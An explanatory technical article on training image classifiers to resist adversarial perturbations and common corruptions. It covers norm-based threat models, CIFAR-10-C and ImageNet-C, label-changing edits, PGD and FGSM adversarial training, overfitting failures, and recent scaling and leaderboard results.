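# Training neural classifiers to withstand adversarial attacks and corrupted inputs

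## Kinds of input change and what robustness means

A neural classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns from labelled examples and can be very accurate on inputs that resemble them. But its accuracy often drops sharply when the input changes in ways that a person would barely notice or could easily ignore. Some of these changes are deliberate. For example, an attacker can compute a faint pattern of pixel changes that makes the classifier mistake a stop sign for something else. Others are accidental, caused by fog, a dirty lens, heavy compression or a dead sensor. Robustness is the ability to keep giving the right answer despite such changes. Several families of training methods aim to provide it. A classifier that withstands one kind of change may fail badly on another, so a claim of robustness means little unless the changes it covers are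 listed.

An image classifier takes as input a list x of numbers, called features. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 features, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The classifier f computes a probability for each class from x and predicts the most probable class. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how badly those probabilities fit the true label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that f assigns to the true class. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.22 when it is 0.8, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to reduce the average loss.

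Work on robustness deals with four versions of an input. The clean version is x itself. The adversarial version is x + δ, where someone has chosen the change δ to make this particular classifier err. The corrupted version, c(x), results from noise, blur, fog or compression that does not depend on the classifier. The masked version is m ⊙ x, where m is a list of ones and zeros and ⊙ multiplies feature by feature, so that some features are set to zero (or to a filler value such as mid-grey). A mask can be random, as when a sensor fails, or adversarial, as when a vandal chooses where to stick tape on a road sign.

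### Measuring the size of a change

In an image of four grey pixels, adding 0.3 to the first and subtracting 0.4 from the second gives the change δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0). The L∞ norm is the largest absolute change, here 0.4. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.7. The L0 norm is the number of features that changed, 2. (L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change doesn't double the count, but the name is standard.) A change that adds 0.2 to all four pixels is smaller than δ in L∞ (0.2) and L2 (0.4), but larger in L1 (0.8) and L0 (4).

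| Change | L∞ | L2 | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, −0.4, 0, 0) | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 2 |
| (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 |

The change to two pixels is larger in L∞ and L2 but smaller in L1 and L0, so calling a change "small" is incomplete without naming the norm.

A norm ball of radius ε is the set of all changes whose norm is at most ε. In *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues use an L∞ radius of 8/255 and an L2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they use an L∞ radius of 4/255. Computers store each colour value in these images as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 8/255 lets every value move by up to eight steps. Moving all 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 picture by eight steps gives an L2 norm of 1.74, and turning a single black pixel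 white gives 1.73. Although their L2 norms are nearly equal, the faint change to the whole picture has an L∞ norm of 0.03, while the change to one pixel has an L∞ norm of 1.

### Worst case and average case

Once the allowed changes are settled, there are two natural ways to score a classifier on them. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write both as objectives that training could minimise:

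worst case: E over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

average case: E over (x, y) of [ E over δ drawn from r of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

E is the expected value, Δ is the set of allowed changes, and r is a probability distribution over changes. For corruptions, c(x) replaces x + δ. In the worst-case line, the maximum is inside the expectation, so the attacker can choose a different δ for each image. An attacker who had to use one δ for all images would be much weaker.

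The two objectives can rank classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose each image has 1,000 allowed changes, all equally likely. On every image, classifier A gives the true class a probability of 0.99 under 999 of the changes and 0.01 under the remaining one. Classifier B gives the true class a probability of 0.99 under every change on 90% of the images, and 0.01 under every change on the other 10%.

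| | Average loss | Worst-case loss | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.015 | 4.6 | 99.9% | 0% |
| B | 0.47 | 0.47 | 90% | 90% |

If the changes are weather, A is plainly the better classifier. If an attacker picks them, A is worthless.

Ordinary testing would almost never expose A's weakness if the bad changes were rare enough. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. A few hundred samples are often enough to estimate an average, but finding the worst case requires a search. Attacks such as projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs the loss in small steps, perform that search, but a failed attack does not prove that no harmful change exists. Croce and colleagues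 point out that computing exact robust accuracy for norm balls is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Accuracy measured under attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change can alter the answer, provides a lower bound.

In high dimensions, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, added to d features, almost always has an L2 norm close to σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 picture and σ = 0.05, that is about 2.8. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) point out in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* that training on Gaussian noise therefore lowers the average loss on a thin shell at that distance but guarantees nothing about the space inside it. The worst-case objective, by contrast, covers the whole ball, including its centre.

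Robey and colleagues propose a compromise. They fix a tolerance ρ, say 1%, and count an image as a failure only if more than a share ρ of the changes around it cause an error. Classifier A, which fails on one change in a thousand, would pass. For general losses, they replace the maximum with the smallest value that the loss exceeds on at most a share ρ of the changes. In the high-dimensional settings they analyse, this relaxed requirement does not reduce clean accuracy, whereas the full worst-case requirement does. They also trained classifiers to withstand 99% of the points in an L∞ ball on CIFAR-10, and these beat every baseline by six percentage points. The relaxed requirement is attractive when changes occur naturally, but it offers little protection against an attacker who searches for the other 1%.

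### Writing a threat model

A threat model specifies Δ or r and states what the attacker wants and knows. Carlini and colleagues ask for one even in research with no security purpose, because without it a claim of robustness is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. The threat model also limits which attacks can refute the claim. If a defence is claimed to be robust up to an L2 norm of 1.5, an attack with a norm of 2 does not refute that claim, though it may be well worth knowing about.

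The first entry is the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any wrong answer or only a particular one. For example, the owner of a malware filter worries about malicious programs being classified as harmless, and hardly about harmless programs being classified as malicious. The next entries describe the changes to the input. For a road sign classifier, the entries might look like this (the values are only illustrative).

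| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Small pixel changes | L∞ norm, radius 8/255; the attacker chooses |
| Patch | One square of 32 × 32 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, anywhere, with any content; the attacker chooses |
| Missing features | Up to 4 of 16 equal blocks greyed out; chance chooses |
| Corruptions | Fifteen named types at five severities, equally weighted |
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything, including the defence |
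| Exclusions | Any change after which people can no longer read the sign |

The patch covers 2% of the picture, but each pixel value inside it can change to anything from 0 to 1, so an L∞ radius isn't a useful description. A patch is an L0 budget with the extra condition that the changed pixels lie together. The share of missing features doesn't fully describe the loss either, because losing scattered single pixels is very different from losing whole blocks. The number of possible masks also matters. A tester can try all 1,820 ways to hide 4 blocks out of 16, but has to sample or search when half of 196 blocks are hidden, because there are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to hide them.

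The US standards institute NIST sets out the standard terms for attackers' knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks (2025). A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls between the two, for instance knowing the architecture but not the parameters. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lists what a defender might reveal or withhold: the architecture, weights, training algorithm, training data, test-time randomness, and query access. It argues that a convincing threat model gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm, and query access.

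Carlini and colleagues assume, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. They let the defender keep a small secret if it is easy to replace and no series of queries can extract it. Random numbers drawn afresh for each input meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because the attacker can recover it by subtraction. A defence that is robust against a white-box attacker is also robust against a black-box one, but the reverse isn't always true, so most serious evaluations start by assuming the attacker has full knowledge.

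### How CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are built

For corruptions, nearly everyone borrows the list that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, drew up. They wrote programs for fifteen types of corruption in four categories:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
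- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruption types has five severity levels, which makes 75 corruptions. Applying each one to the ImageNet validation images produced ImageNet-C, and doing the same with CIFAR-10 produced CIFAR-10-C. Where possible, corruptions of the same type vary between images, so every image gets its own fog cloud. ImageNet-C images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

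Hendrycks and Dietterich intended the collection for testing only, to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it was not trained on. They ask researchers not to train on the fifteen types, and to say so if they do. They supply one extra type per category for further experiments. CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C are average-case tests because the score is an average over types and severities. A classifier can therefore score well overall and still perform very badly on one type, such as fog.

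These corrupted images lie far outside the usual norm balls. Brightening a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale is a minor change to a viewer, but it has an L∞ norm of 0.1, three times the RobustBench radius, and an L2 norm of 5.5, eleven times the RobustBench radius. Kireev and colleagues measured the corruptions of CIFAR-10-C and found average L2 norms about ten times the radius of 0.1 that worked well for them in training. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) shows an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip under Gaussian noise, motion blur and a shift in colour saturation. The rose hip is still obvious, although each change has an L∞ norm of 240/255, sixty times the standard ImageNet radius. A guarantee inside the ball therefore implies nothing about blur or fog, and any benefit there has to be shown by experiment.

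Enlarging the ball to include the corruptions would make it too large to be useful. In an L∞ ball of radius 240/255, nearly every feature can take nearly any value, so the ball also contains images of practically every other class.

### Changes that alter the true label

If a mask hides both digits on a round, red-bordered 80 sign, the sign is still recognizable as a speed-limit sign, but neither a classifier nor a driver can recover the limit from the image. Scoring the classifier's answer as an error would penalize it for lacking information that the image does not contain. Training on the image with the label "80" would be worse, because the classifier could lower the loss only by guessing from the surroundings, such as a stretch of motorway in the background.

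Some masks change the correct label. On an 80 speed limit sign, white tape over the two left-hand strokes of the 8 turns it into a 3. People now read the sign as 30, so a classifier that still answers 80 has made a dangerous mistake. An evaluation that keeps the original label would count that answer as correct.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, base their argument on cases like this second one. They assume an oracle, in practice a panel of people, that gives every image its true label or declares it unreadable. An ordinary adversarial example is a small change that alters the classifier's answer but is assumed to leave the oracle's label the same. An invariance-based adversarial example is a small change that alters the oracle's label to another valid class but leaves the classifier's answer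 the same. For each image there is a smallest change that turns it into another class. A classifier trained for a radius below that size may still make errors on larger harmless changes, while one trained for a radius above it must give the same answer even after a change that alters the true label. A distance that always placed images of the same class nearer than images of other classes would remove this tradeoff, but finding one is as hard as the original task, because anyone who had it could classify perfectly by looking up the nearest labelled example.

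They tested this on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the closest training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations, and copied parts of the difference into the test image. Forty people then labelled the results. With the L0 version, which changed about 26 pixels in a typical success, at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit for 55 of the 100 images. At an L∞ radius of 0.4, the program succeeded on 37 of the 100. Editing by hand within the same radius succeeded on 88% of 50 images.

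The clearest failure was a certified classifier, proven to be at least 87% accurate on the test set at L∞ radius 0.4. On the 100 images that the program had made at that radius, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, the match with people fell to 12%. The proof was valid, but it guaranteed that the answer would not change, and for many of these images it should have changed. Adversarially trained classifiers also agreed with people less often on the altered digits as the training radius increased. An undefended network agreed with people more often than any of the robust ones.

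Tramèr and colleagues attribute such a classifier's good results in ordinary tests to the data. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, and the dataset has very few of the in-between images that would expose the fault. The number of bright pixels, for example, predicts the digit 8 fairly well within MNIST and remains predictive under a lot of noise, although it has little to do with being an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made the classifiers agree more with the human labels, but at large radii they still did worse than the undefended network.

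The standard CIFAR-10 benchmark uses a radius of 8/255, nearly thirteen times smaller than 0.4, but even there some altered images no longer fit their labels. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier that kept 73.71% accuracy at this radius under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. They then showed the 2,629 altered images that it got wrong to three people and to the language model GPT-4. By their criterion, 727 of the images no longer fitted their labels. In 39% of those, the picture had come to resemble a different class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier. Assuming people would get all the remaining images right, human accuracy on the attacked test set is about 90%. Dropping the 727 images raises the classifier's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

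The three raters all belonged to the research team, and 32 × 32 pictures are hard to read, so the exact share should be treated with some caution. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) gives some support to the direction of the finding. It reports that attacks within 8/255 "not infrequently" changed what people saw, though it gives no count. RobustBench chose its radii on the assumption that no change within them alters an image's true label. This assumption fails for a small share of images, so a classifier with a perfect score at 8/255 would be keeping the original label on some images where it no longer applies. Less is known about larger changes. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which concerns large changes that leave the classifier's answer the same, treats it as an open question whether robustness to small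 changes carries over to them.

### Separating safe from unsafe changes by direction

Norms fail here because they measure only the size of a change, not its direction. Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure, Projected Displacement, that depends on both. It uses training images from classes other than that of the input x, with 50 images per class in their ImageNet experiments. The direction from x towards each of these images counts as unsafe, since moving far enough along it leads to another class. For a change δ, the method computes how far δ moves x along each unsafe direction, divides this by half the distance from x to that direction's image, and keeps the largest result.

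For example, with two features, let x be (0.2, 0.2) and let the only example of another class be at (0.8, 0.2), a distance of 0.6 away. The change (0.15, 0) moves x 0.15 towards that example and scores 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5, where 0.3 is half the distance. The change (0, 0.6) is four times as long but scores 0 because it is at right angles to the unsafe direction. The score therefore depends on direction as well as length. Because the unsafe directions start from x, the same δ can be harmless on one image and serious on another.

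On ImageNet, Muthukumar and colleagues applied 30 types of corruption at five severities to 5,000 images. For unsafe changes, they used the difference between two images of different classes, which amounts to swapping one image for the other. A single threshold on their measure classified most corruptions as safe and the swaps as unsafe, which no L∞ threshold could do. Weather and digital corruptions at high severity were still classified as unsafe, which is reasonable because they leave little of the original image.

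Whole-picture swaps are an easy test, though, because they change the image along the kind of direction the method uses to build its measure. An edit of twenty pixels that turns a 3 into a 5 would be harder. The measure may also miss the blanked-out speed sign, since hiding the digits need not bring the image any closer to another class. A variant that counts only changes inside the object's outline might help there. In theory, the true labelling would never count as fragile under an exact version of the measure, but computing that version requires the true label of every possible image, an obstacle Tramèr and colleagues had already encountered.

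The measure also changes the leaderboard somewhat. At an L∞ radius of 16/255, the best of six leading ImageNet classifiers rose from 25% robust accuracy to 32% when only changes with a low Projected Displacement counted, and the worst rose from 4% to 17%. Part of the rise may come from a weaker attack. The evaluation took ordinary L∞ attacks and pulled them back into the permitted set, and a new search within that set might have found more errors.

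### Inputs other than images

Most of the evidence on robust training concerns images, many of them very small. NIST gives a practical reason for the focus on images, which is that pixel values vary continuously, so an attacker can follow the gradient of the loss directly. Words do not vary continuously, and a small edit can change the correct label. Deleting "not" from a film review changes one word but reverses the reviewer's opinion, so a small L0 norm does not guarantee that the label stays the same. For malware, Carlini and colleagues note that the size of the change may not matter, because the attacker can rewrite as much of the program as they like if it still does the intended harm.

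## Adversarial training step by step

Adversarial training lowers the worst-case loss by attacking the classifier while it learns. Before each update of the parameters, an attack looks for harmful changes to the current batch of images, and the update then reduces the loss on the altered images. With θ for the parameters, the objective is

min over θ of Σ over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

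Because the exact maximum can't be computed in practice, training uses an attack to find an approximate δ. The loss at that δ can't exceed the true maximum, so training reduces a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If the attack is weak, this bound can fall even if the worst-case loss does not.

### The PGD training loop

Madry and colleagues introduced the version that uses PGD in 2017, and it remains the standard baseline. For an L∞ ball of radius ε, with K attack steps of size α and a learning rate η, the loop is:

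```
for each batch (x, y):
    δ ← random values, uniform between −ε and ε
    repeat K times:
        g ← gradient of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) with respect to δ
        δ ← δ + α · sign(g)                  (signed gradient step)
        δ ← δ limited to [−ε, ε]             (projection)
        δ ← (x + δ limited to [0, 1]) − x    (clipping)
    θ ← θ − η · gradient of ℓ(f_θ(x + δ), y) with respect to θ
```

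The random start varies the point from which the attack begins. The gradient g gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. Using only its sign moves every value by the full α, which is the best use of an L∞ budget because that budget limits each value separately. For an L2 ball, the step follows g itself, scaled to length α. Projection moves any value outside the ball back to its surface, and clipping keeps the result a valid image.

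The parameters stay fixed during the attack. The last line then updates them while holding δ fixed. If δ were the unique worst perturbation, the gradient used in this update would be the exact gradient of the worst-case loss.

### A linear classifier worked by hand

A linear classifier with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, computes a score w·x + b and predicts its sign. Its margin on an example is m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right, and its cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). The loss grows as the margin shrinks, so the attacker tries to make the margin as small as possible.

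Adding δ changes the margin by Σ y·w_i·δ_i. Each δ_i can take any value between −ε and ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can minimise the sum term by term. The best choice is δ_i = −ε·y·sign(w_i), which turns each term into −ε|w_i|. Adding them up gives

lowest margin = m − ε Σ |w_i| = m − ε‖w‖₁

An L∞ attack of radius ε therefore lowers the margin by exactly ε times the L1 norm of the weights, as long as clipping does not reduce the perturbation.

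For example, let w = (2, −1, 0.5), b = −0.5, x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) and y = +1. The margin m is 1.2 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4. The L1 norm of the weights is 3.5, so an attack with ε = 0.1 should reduce the margin to 0.05. PGD with α = 0.1 reaches this value in two steps. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is −y·w/(1 + e^m), and its signs are (−, +, −) at every point.

| | δ | Margin | Loss |
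|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | (0, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Random start | (0.05, −0.02, −0.06) | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| After step 1 | (−0.05, 0.08, −0.10) | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| After step 2 | (−0.10, 0.10, −0.10) | 0.05 | 0.67 |

The random start happened to help the classifier slightly. Step 1 moved the change to the third feature to −0.16, and projection brought it back to −0.10. The attacked input is (0.5, 0.5, 0.1). All three values lie between 0 and 1, so clipping changed nothing. If the third feature of x had been 0.05, clipping would have limited its change to −0.05, and the margin would have dropped by 0.325 instead of 0.35. With the original x and ε = 0.2, the margin drops by 0.7 and the prediction becomes wrong.

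The weight update now moves w in the direction y(x + δ), which equals y·x − ε·sign(w), whereas ordinary training would use y·x alone. The extra term pulls every weight towards zero by the same amount, much as an L1 penalty would, but the pull shrinks once an example has a large margin under attack.

The formula also shows why attacks do much more damage than noise. Suppose a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 has 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01. At ε = 8/255, the attack lowers the margin by 0.96. Random changes of the same size, with each sign chosen by a coin flip, mostly cancel out and typically shift the margin by about 0.017. The ratio of the two shifts is √3,072, or about 55, and grows with the number of features.

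In a deep network, only the first layer is linear in the input. The signs of the gradient can therefore change as δ changes, so the attack has to take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

### Steps, step size and radius

On CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the usual choice is ten steps of 2/255. Bartoldson and colleagues use it in their record runs. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for its baselines, with 100 passes through the data (epochs). A pixel value that starts at one edge of the ball may have to move up to 16/255 to reach the other edge, and ten steps of 2/255 cover 20/255. With steps below 1.6/255, some values could not reach the other edge in ten steps.

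With those ten steps, a training iteration takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Each step needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to the input, although the backward pass can skip the gradients of the weights.

On ImageNet, researchers use fewer attack steps. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) split training into a long stage that uses little compute per image and a short stage that uses more, and varied the number of steps in each. They trained a mid-sized vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, and tested it against a 20-step attack at radius 4/255. Going from one step to three in the long stage doubled that stage's compute and left robust accuracy at 52.5%. The same change in the short stage raised robust accuracy from 50.6%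 to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%. Shrinking the images to 112 × 112 pixels in the long stage cut the compute by three quarters and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points and robust accuracy by 2.0. Most of the training can therefore use a weak attack on small images, provided that a stronger attack on full-size images follows.

A larger radius requires no extra computation, but it lowers clean accuracy. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) trained three ImageNet networks at 16/255, four times today's usual radius, with 30 attack steps on 64 or 128 GPUs. Clean accuracy fell by 25, 22 and 20 points, with the largest network losing least. Adapting the radius to each training image recovered more than 10 points of clean accuracy and improved robustness to small changes, but accuracy against attacks at the full 16/255 fell by 13 points. The gain came largely from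 requiring robustness to smaller changes, which is sensible if the threat model need not include the largest ones.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes much less computation than ten-step PGD because it takes a single signed step of size ε from x, which lands on a corner of the ball. This would be a perfect attack against the linear classifier above, because the gradient has the same signs everywhere. Against a network, it works only while the loss is close to linear throughout the ball, and a network trained on FGSM examples can lower its training loss by breaking that condition. For example, the loss along one direction might rise to a peak halfway to the edge of the ball and fall back to a low value at the edge. FGSM would step straight to the edge and miss the peak, which PGD would find by taking steps of a quarter of the radius.

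De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, show the collapse in their training curves. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. At radius 8/255, training looked normal until about midway, when accuracy against FGSM on the training images spiked and accuracy under a multi-step attack dropped to nearly zero. At 24/255, the network had lost all its robustness to multi-step attacks by the third epoch but still scored well against FGSM. Someone who monitored only accuracy against FGSM, the attack used in training, would have mistaken the collapse for an improvement.

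The damage can also be partial. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes a large ImageNet model that was more accurate than the medium-sized version under a ten-step attack (52.22% against 51.50%) but reached only 43.78% in the main evaluation. Retraining the large model with two attack steps raised that figure to 47.60%.

Adding noise is the remedy that takes the least computation. Wong and colleagues found in 2020 that starting from a random point in the ball and lengthening the step to 1.25ε prevents the collapse at moderate radii. A later variant, N-FGSM, draws the noise from a ball twice as large, takes a step of ε and skips the projection. It works at larger radii with no extra computation, but training still collapses once the radius is large enough. Beyond that point, the training loss needs an added penalty that keeps the network close to linear inside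 the ball. One such penalty, GradAlign, raises the loss when the gradients at the clean image and at a randomly perturbed copy point in different directions.

De Palma and colleagues tried another approach, taken from certified training, which produces networks whose robustness is easier to prove. Interval bound propagation computes a range for every unit that contains the unit's value for any input in the ball. In the first layer, the range extends ε‖w‖₁ either side of the clean value, the same quantity as in the linear example, and the ranges widen further in later layers. These ranges give an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Mixing a small amount of this bound into the training loss prevented the collapse at both radii, even with plain FGSM.

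Their version that needs the least compute, ForwAbs, replaces every weight with its absolute value, passes the width of the ball through the network once, and adds the total width at the output to the loss. (For a linear classifier with a single score, that penalty is 2ε‖w‖₁.) At a radius of 24/255, single-step training with certified methods produced more robust networks than training with five-step PGD and took less time. But most people train for a much smaller radius, and at 8/255 the method that tightened the bounds most was also the least robust of the three they tried.

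### Robust overfitting

Stronger attacks in training avoid the collapse, but another problem appears later and more slowly. Ordinary networks tend to keep improving on test images, or at least not to get worse, long after they fit their training images perfectly. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that adversarially trained networks instead become less robust on test images as training continues. They repeated Madry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, in which the learning rate drops at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy on the test set reached 56.8% shortly after the first drop, then declined to 48.6% over the rest of training, even as the loss on attacked training images kept falling.

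The same decline in robust accuracy occurred on every dataset tested. With L∞ attacks, it fell from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and from 37.3% to 14.5% on ImageNet. Accuracy also declined with L2 attacks. Lowering the learning rate more smoothly made the accuracy curve smoother but did not prevent the decline, and peak accuracy was lower. Wider networks reached higher peak accuracy, but it still fell afterward.

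| | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Attack used in training | One step | One step or many |
| Onset | Sudden | Gradual, after the learning rate first drops |
| On training images | Accuracy against the one-step attack spikes | Loss under attack keeps falling |
| On held-out images, multi-step attack | Accuracy falls to about zero | Accuracy falls by roughly 7 to 23 points in these L∞ runs |

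Holding back some training images and running a multi-step attack on them after every epoch is enough to catch either problem. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 images and kept the version of the network that did best on them, a form of early stopping. For a small residual network on CIFAR-10, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy, just short of the 53.3% they got by choosing the version on the test set. None of the usual remedies for overfitting did better on its own by the end of training. Penalties on the size of the weights gave 47.0% or less, blending pairs of training images gave 50.9%, and cutout gave 51.2%. The exception was adding extra images labelled by an ordinary classifier, which gave 59.8% when combined with early stopping.

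The finding also cast doubt on earlier progress, because much of the apparent gain from new algorithms in those years came from when people stopped training. TRADES, a loss that balances clean and robust accuracy, had reached 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which most people considered a clear advance over PGD training. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% with plain PGD training by stopping it early, using the same architecture and 20-step attack. When TRADES was trained to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

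### What raised robust accuracy after 2018

Results from plain PGD training have hardly improved. In 2026, Gonçalves and colleagues measured 44.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.04% clean accuracy for an 18-layer residual network trained this way on CIFAR-10. The best networks now score about 30 percentage points higher under the same attack. They use much the same training loop, and most of the difference comes from more images, larger networks and longer training.

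The extra images are synthetic. They come from diffusion models, which generate pictures by removing noise step by step and can produce millions of images resembling those in CIFAR-10. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied the share of generated images and kept the rest of the training recipe fixed. They measured these robust accuracies under a 40-step PGD attack.

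| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 10% | 88.89% | 62.63% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Both columns gain 17 points, which is striking because improving one has usually meant lowering the other. Part of the gain is specific to vision transformers, which do badly on small datasets. But Bartoldson and colleagues found something similar with convolutional networks. One trained without any real photographs reached 71.7% under AutoAttack, above the previous record. Robust overfitting is also less of a worry with this much data. Wu and colleagues kept the last version of each network and did not stop early.

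Larger networks improve robustness only if the training data grows too. On ImageNet alone, Wang and colleagues' largest transformer at that stage was slightly less robust than one about half its size (54.8% against 55.0%). After both trained longer on a dataset ten times as big, the larger one was more robust (60.5% against 58.3%).

Weight averaging is an addition that takes less computation. The training program keeps a running average of the parameters θ and updates it after every step as 0.995 × average + 0.005 × θ, so the average mostly reflects the last few hundred steps. The averaged network is the one to test and deploy. Bartoldson and colleagues used averaging in all their runs, so their results do not show how much it contributes.

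What those runs do show is how to divide a fixed amount of computing between network and data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained convolutional networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the curve

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

to the resulting loss, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E depend on how realistic the generated images are. With good images, the best policy is to increase N and D at about the same rate. With poor images, extra data helps less, and more of the budget should go to the network.

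By this standard, the previous record holder was too large for its data. A network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, trained with the same total compute, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one point higher. Scaling everything up then produced the network with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train.

The fitted curve levels off near 90%, close to their estimate of human accuracy on the attacked images. Reaching that level by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ operations, which they estimate at 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs. The details are doubtful because the curve is extrapolated over nine orders of magnitude, and it covers only one family of networks and one training recipe. Wu and colleagues have already exceeded the 73.71% with a different architecture. It seems safer to conclude that each further percentage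 point gained from scale will take far more compute than the last.

### The best current results

The highest published robust accuracy found for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 75.28%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) achieved it without new training, by inserting a small operation before every activation function in Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network. A pass over the training images gives each channel's mean and standard deviation. The operation then replaces any value within a set number of standard deviations of the mean with the mean, and leaves other values unchanged. If a channel has a mean of 0.2 and the cutoff distance is 0.1, a value of 0.27 becomes 0.2 and 0.35 stays the same. This removes small adversarial shifts around the mean and hardly changes clean accuracy, which is 93.6%.

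The operation can make a network look more robust than it is, because its gradient is zero inside the flattened range and a gradient-based attack gets no signal through it there. Gonçalves and colleagues note that an earlier defence, k-WTA, which suppressed all but the largest activations, owed its apparent robustness partly to obstructed gradients. AutoAttack partly guards against this problem by including one attack that needs no gradients. A stronger test would use an attack that ignores the operation when computing gradients but applies it when computing the network's output.

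Wu and colleagues' large vision transformer reaches 74.97% robust accuracy and 95.76% clean accuracy through training alone. Its robust accuracy is 0.31 points below MeanSparse's, a difference of 31 test images out of 10,000. Most of the gain again came from larger models and longer training. Their medium-sized model scored 71.31% after 2,000 epochs and 72.52% after three times as many. The large model scored 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. Given the doubt over MeanSparse's gradients and the transformer's two-point lead in clean accuracy, the transformer has the better claim to be the strongest CIFAR-10 classifier.

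Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, surveyed the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026 and found MeanSparse at the top for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but the newest entry dated from 2024. The best ImageNet result is well above the leaderboard's top entry. MeanSparse reaches 62.12% at radius 4/255, while Wang and colleagues report 71.0% for a transformer with a billion parameters.

| Classifier | Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
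|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training, 18 layers (Gonçalves and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 85.04% | 44.28% |
| Scaled convolutional network (Bartoldson and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
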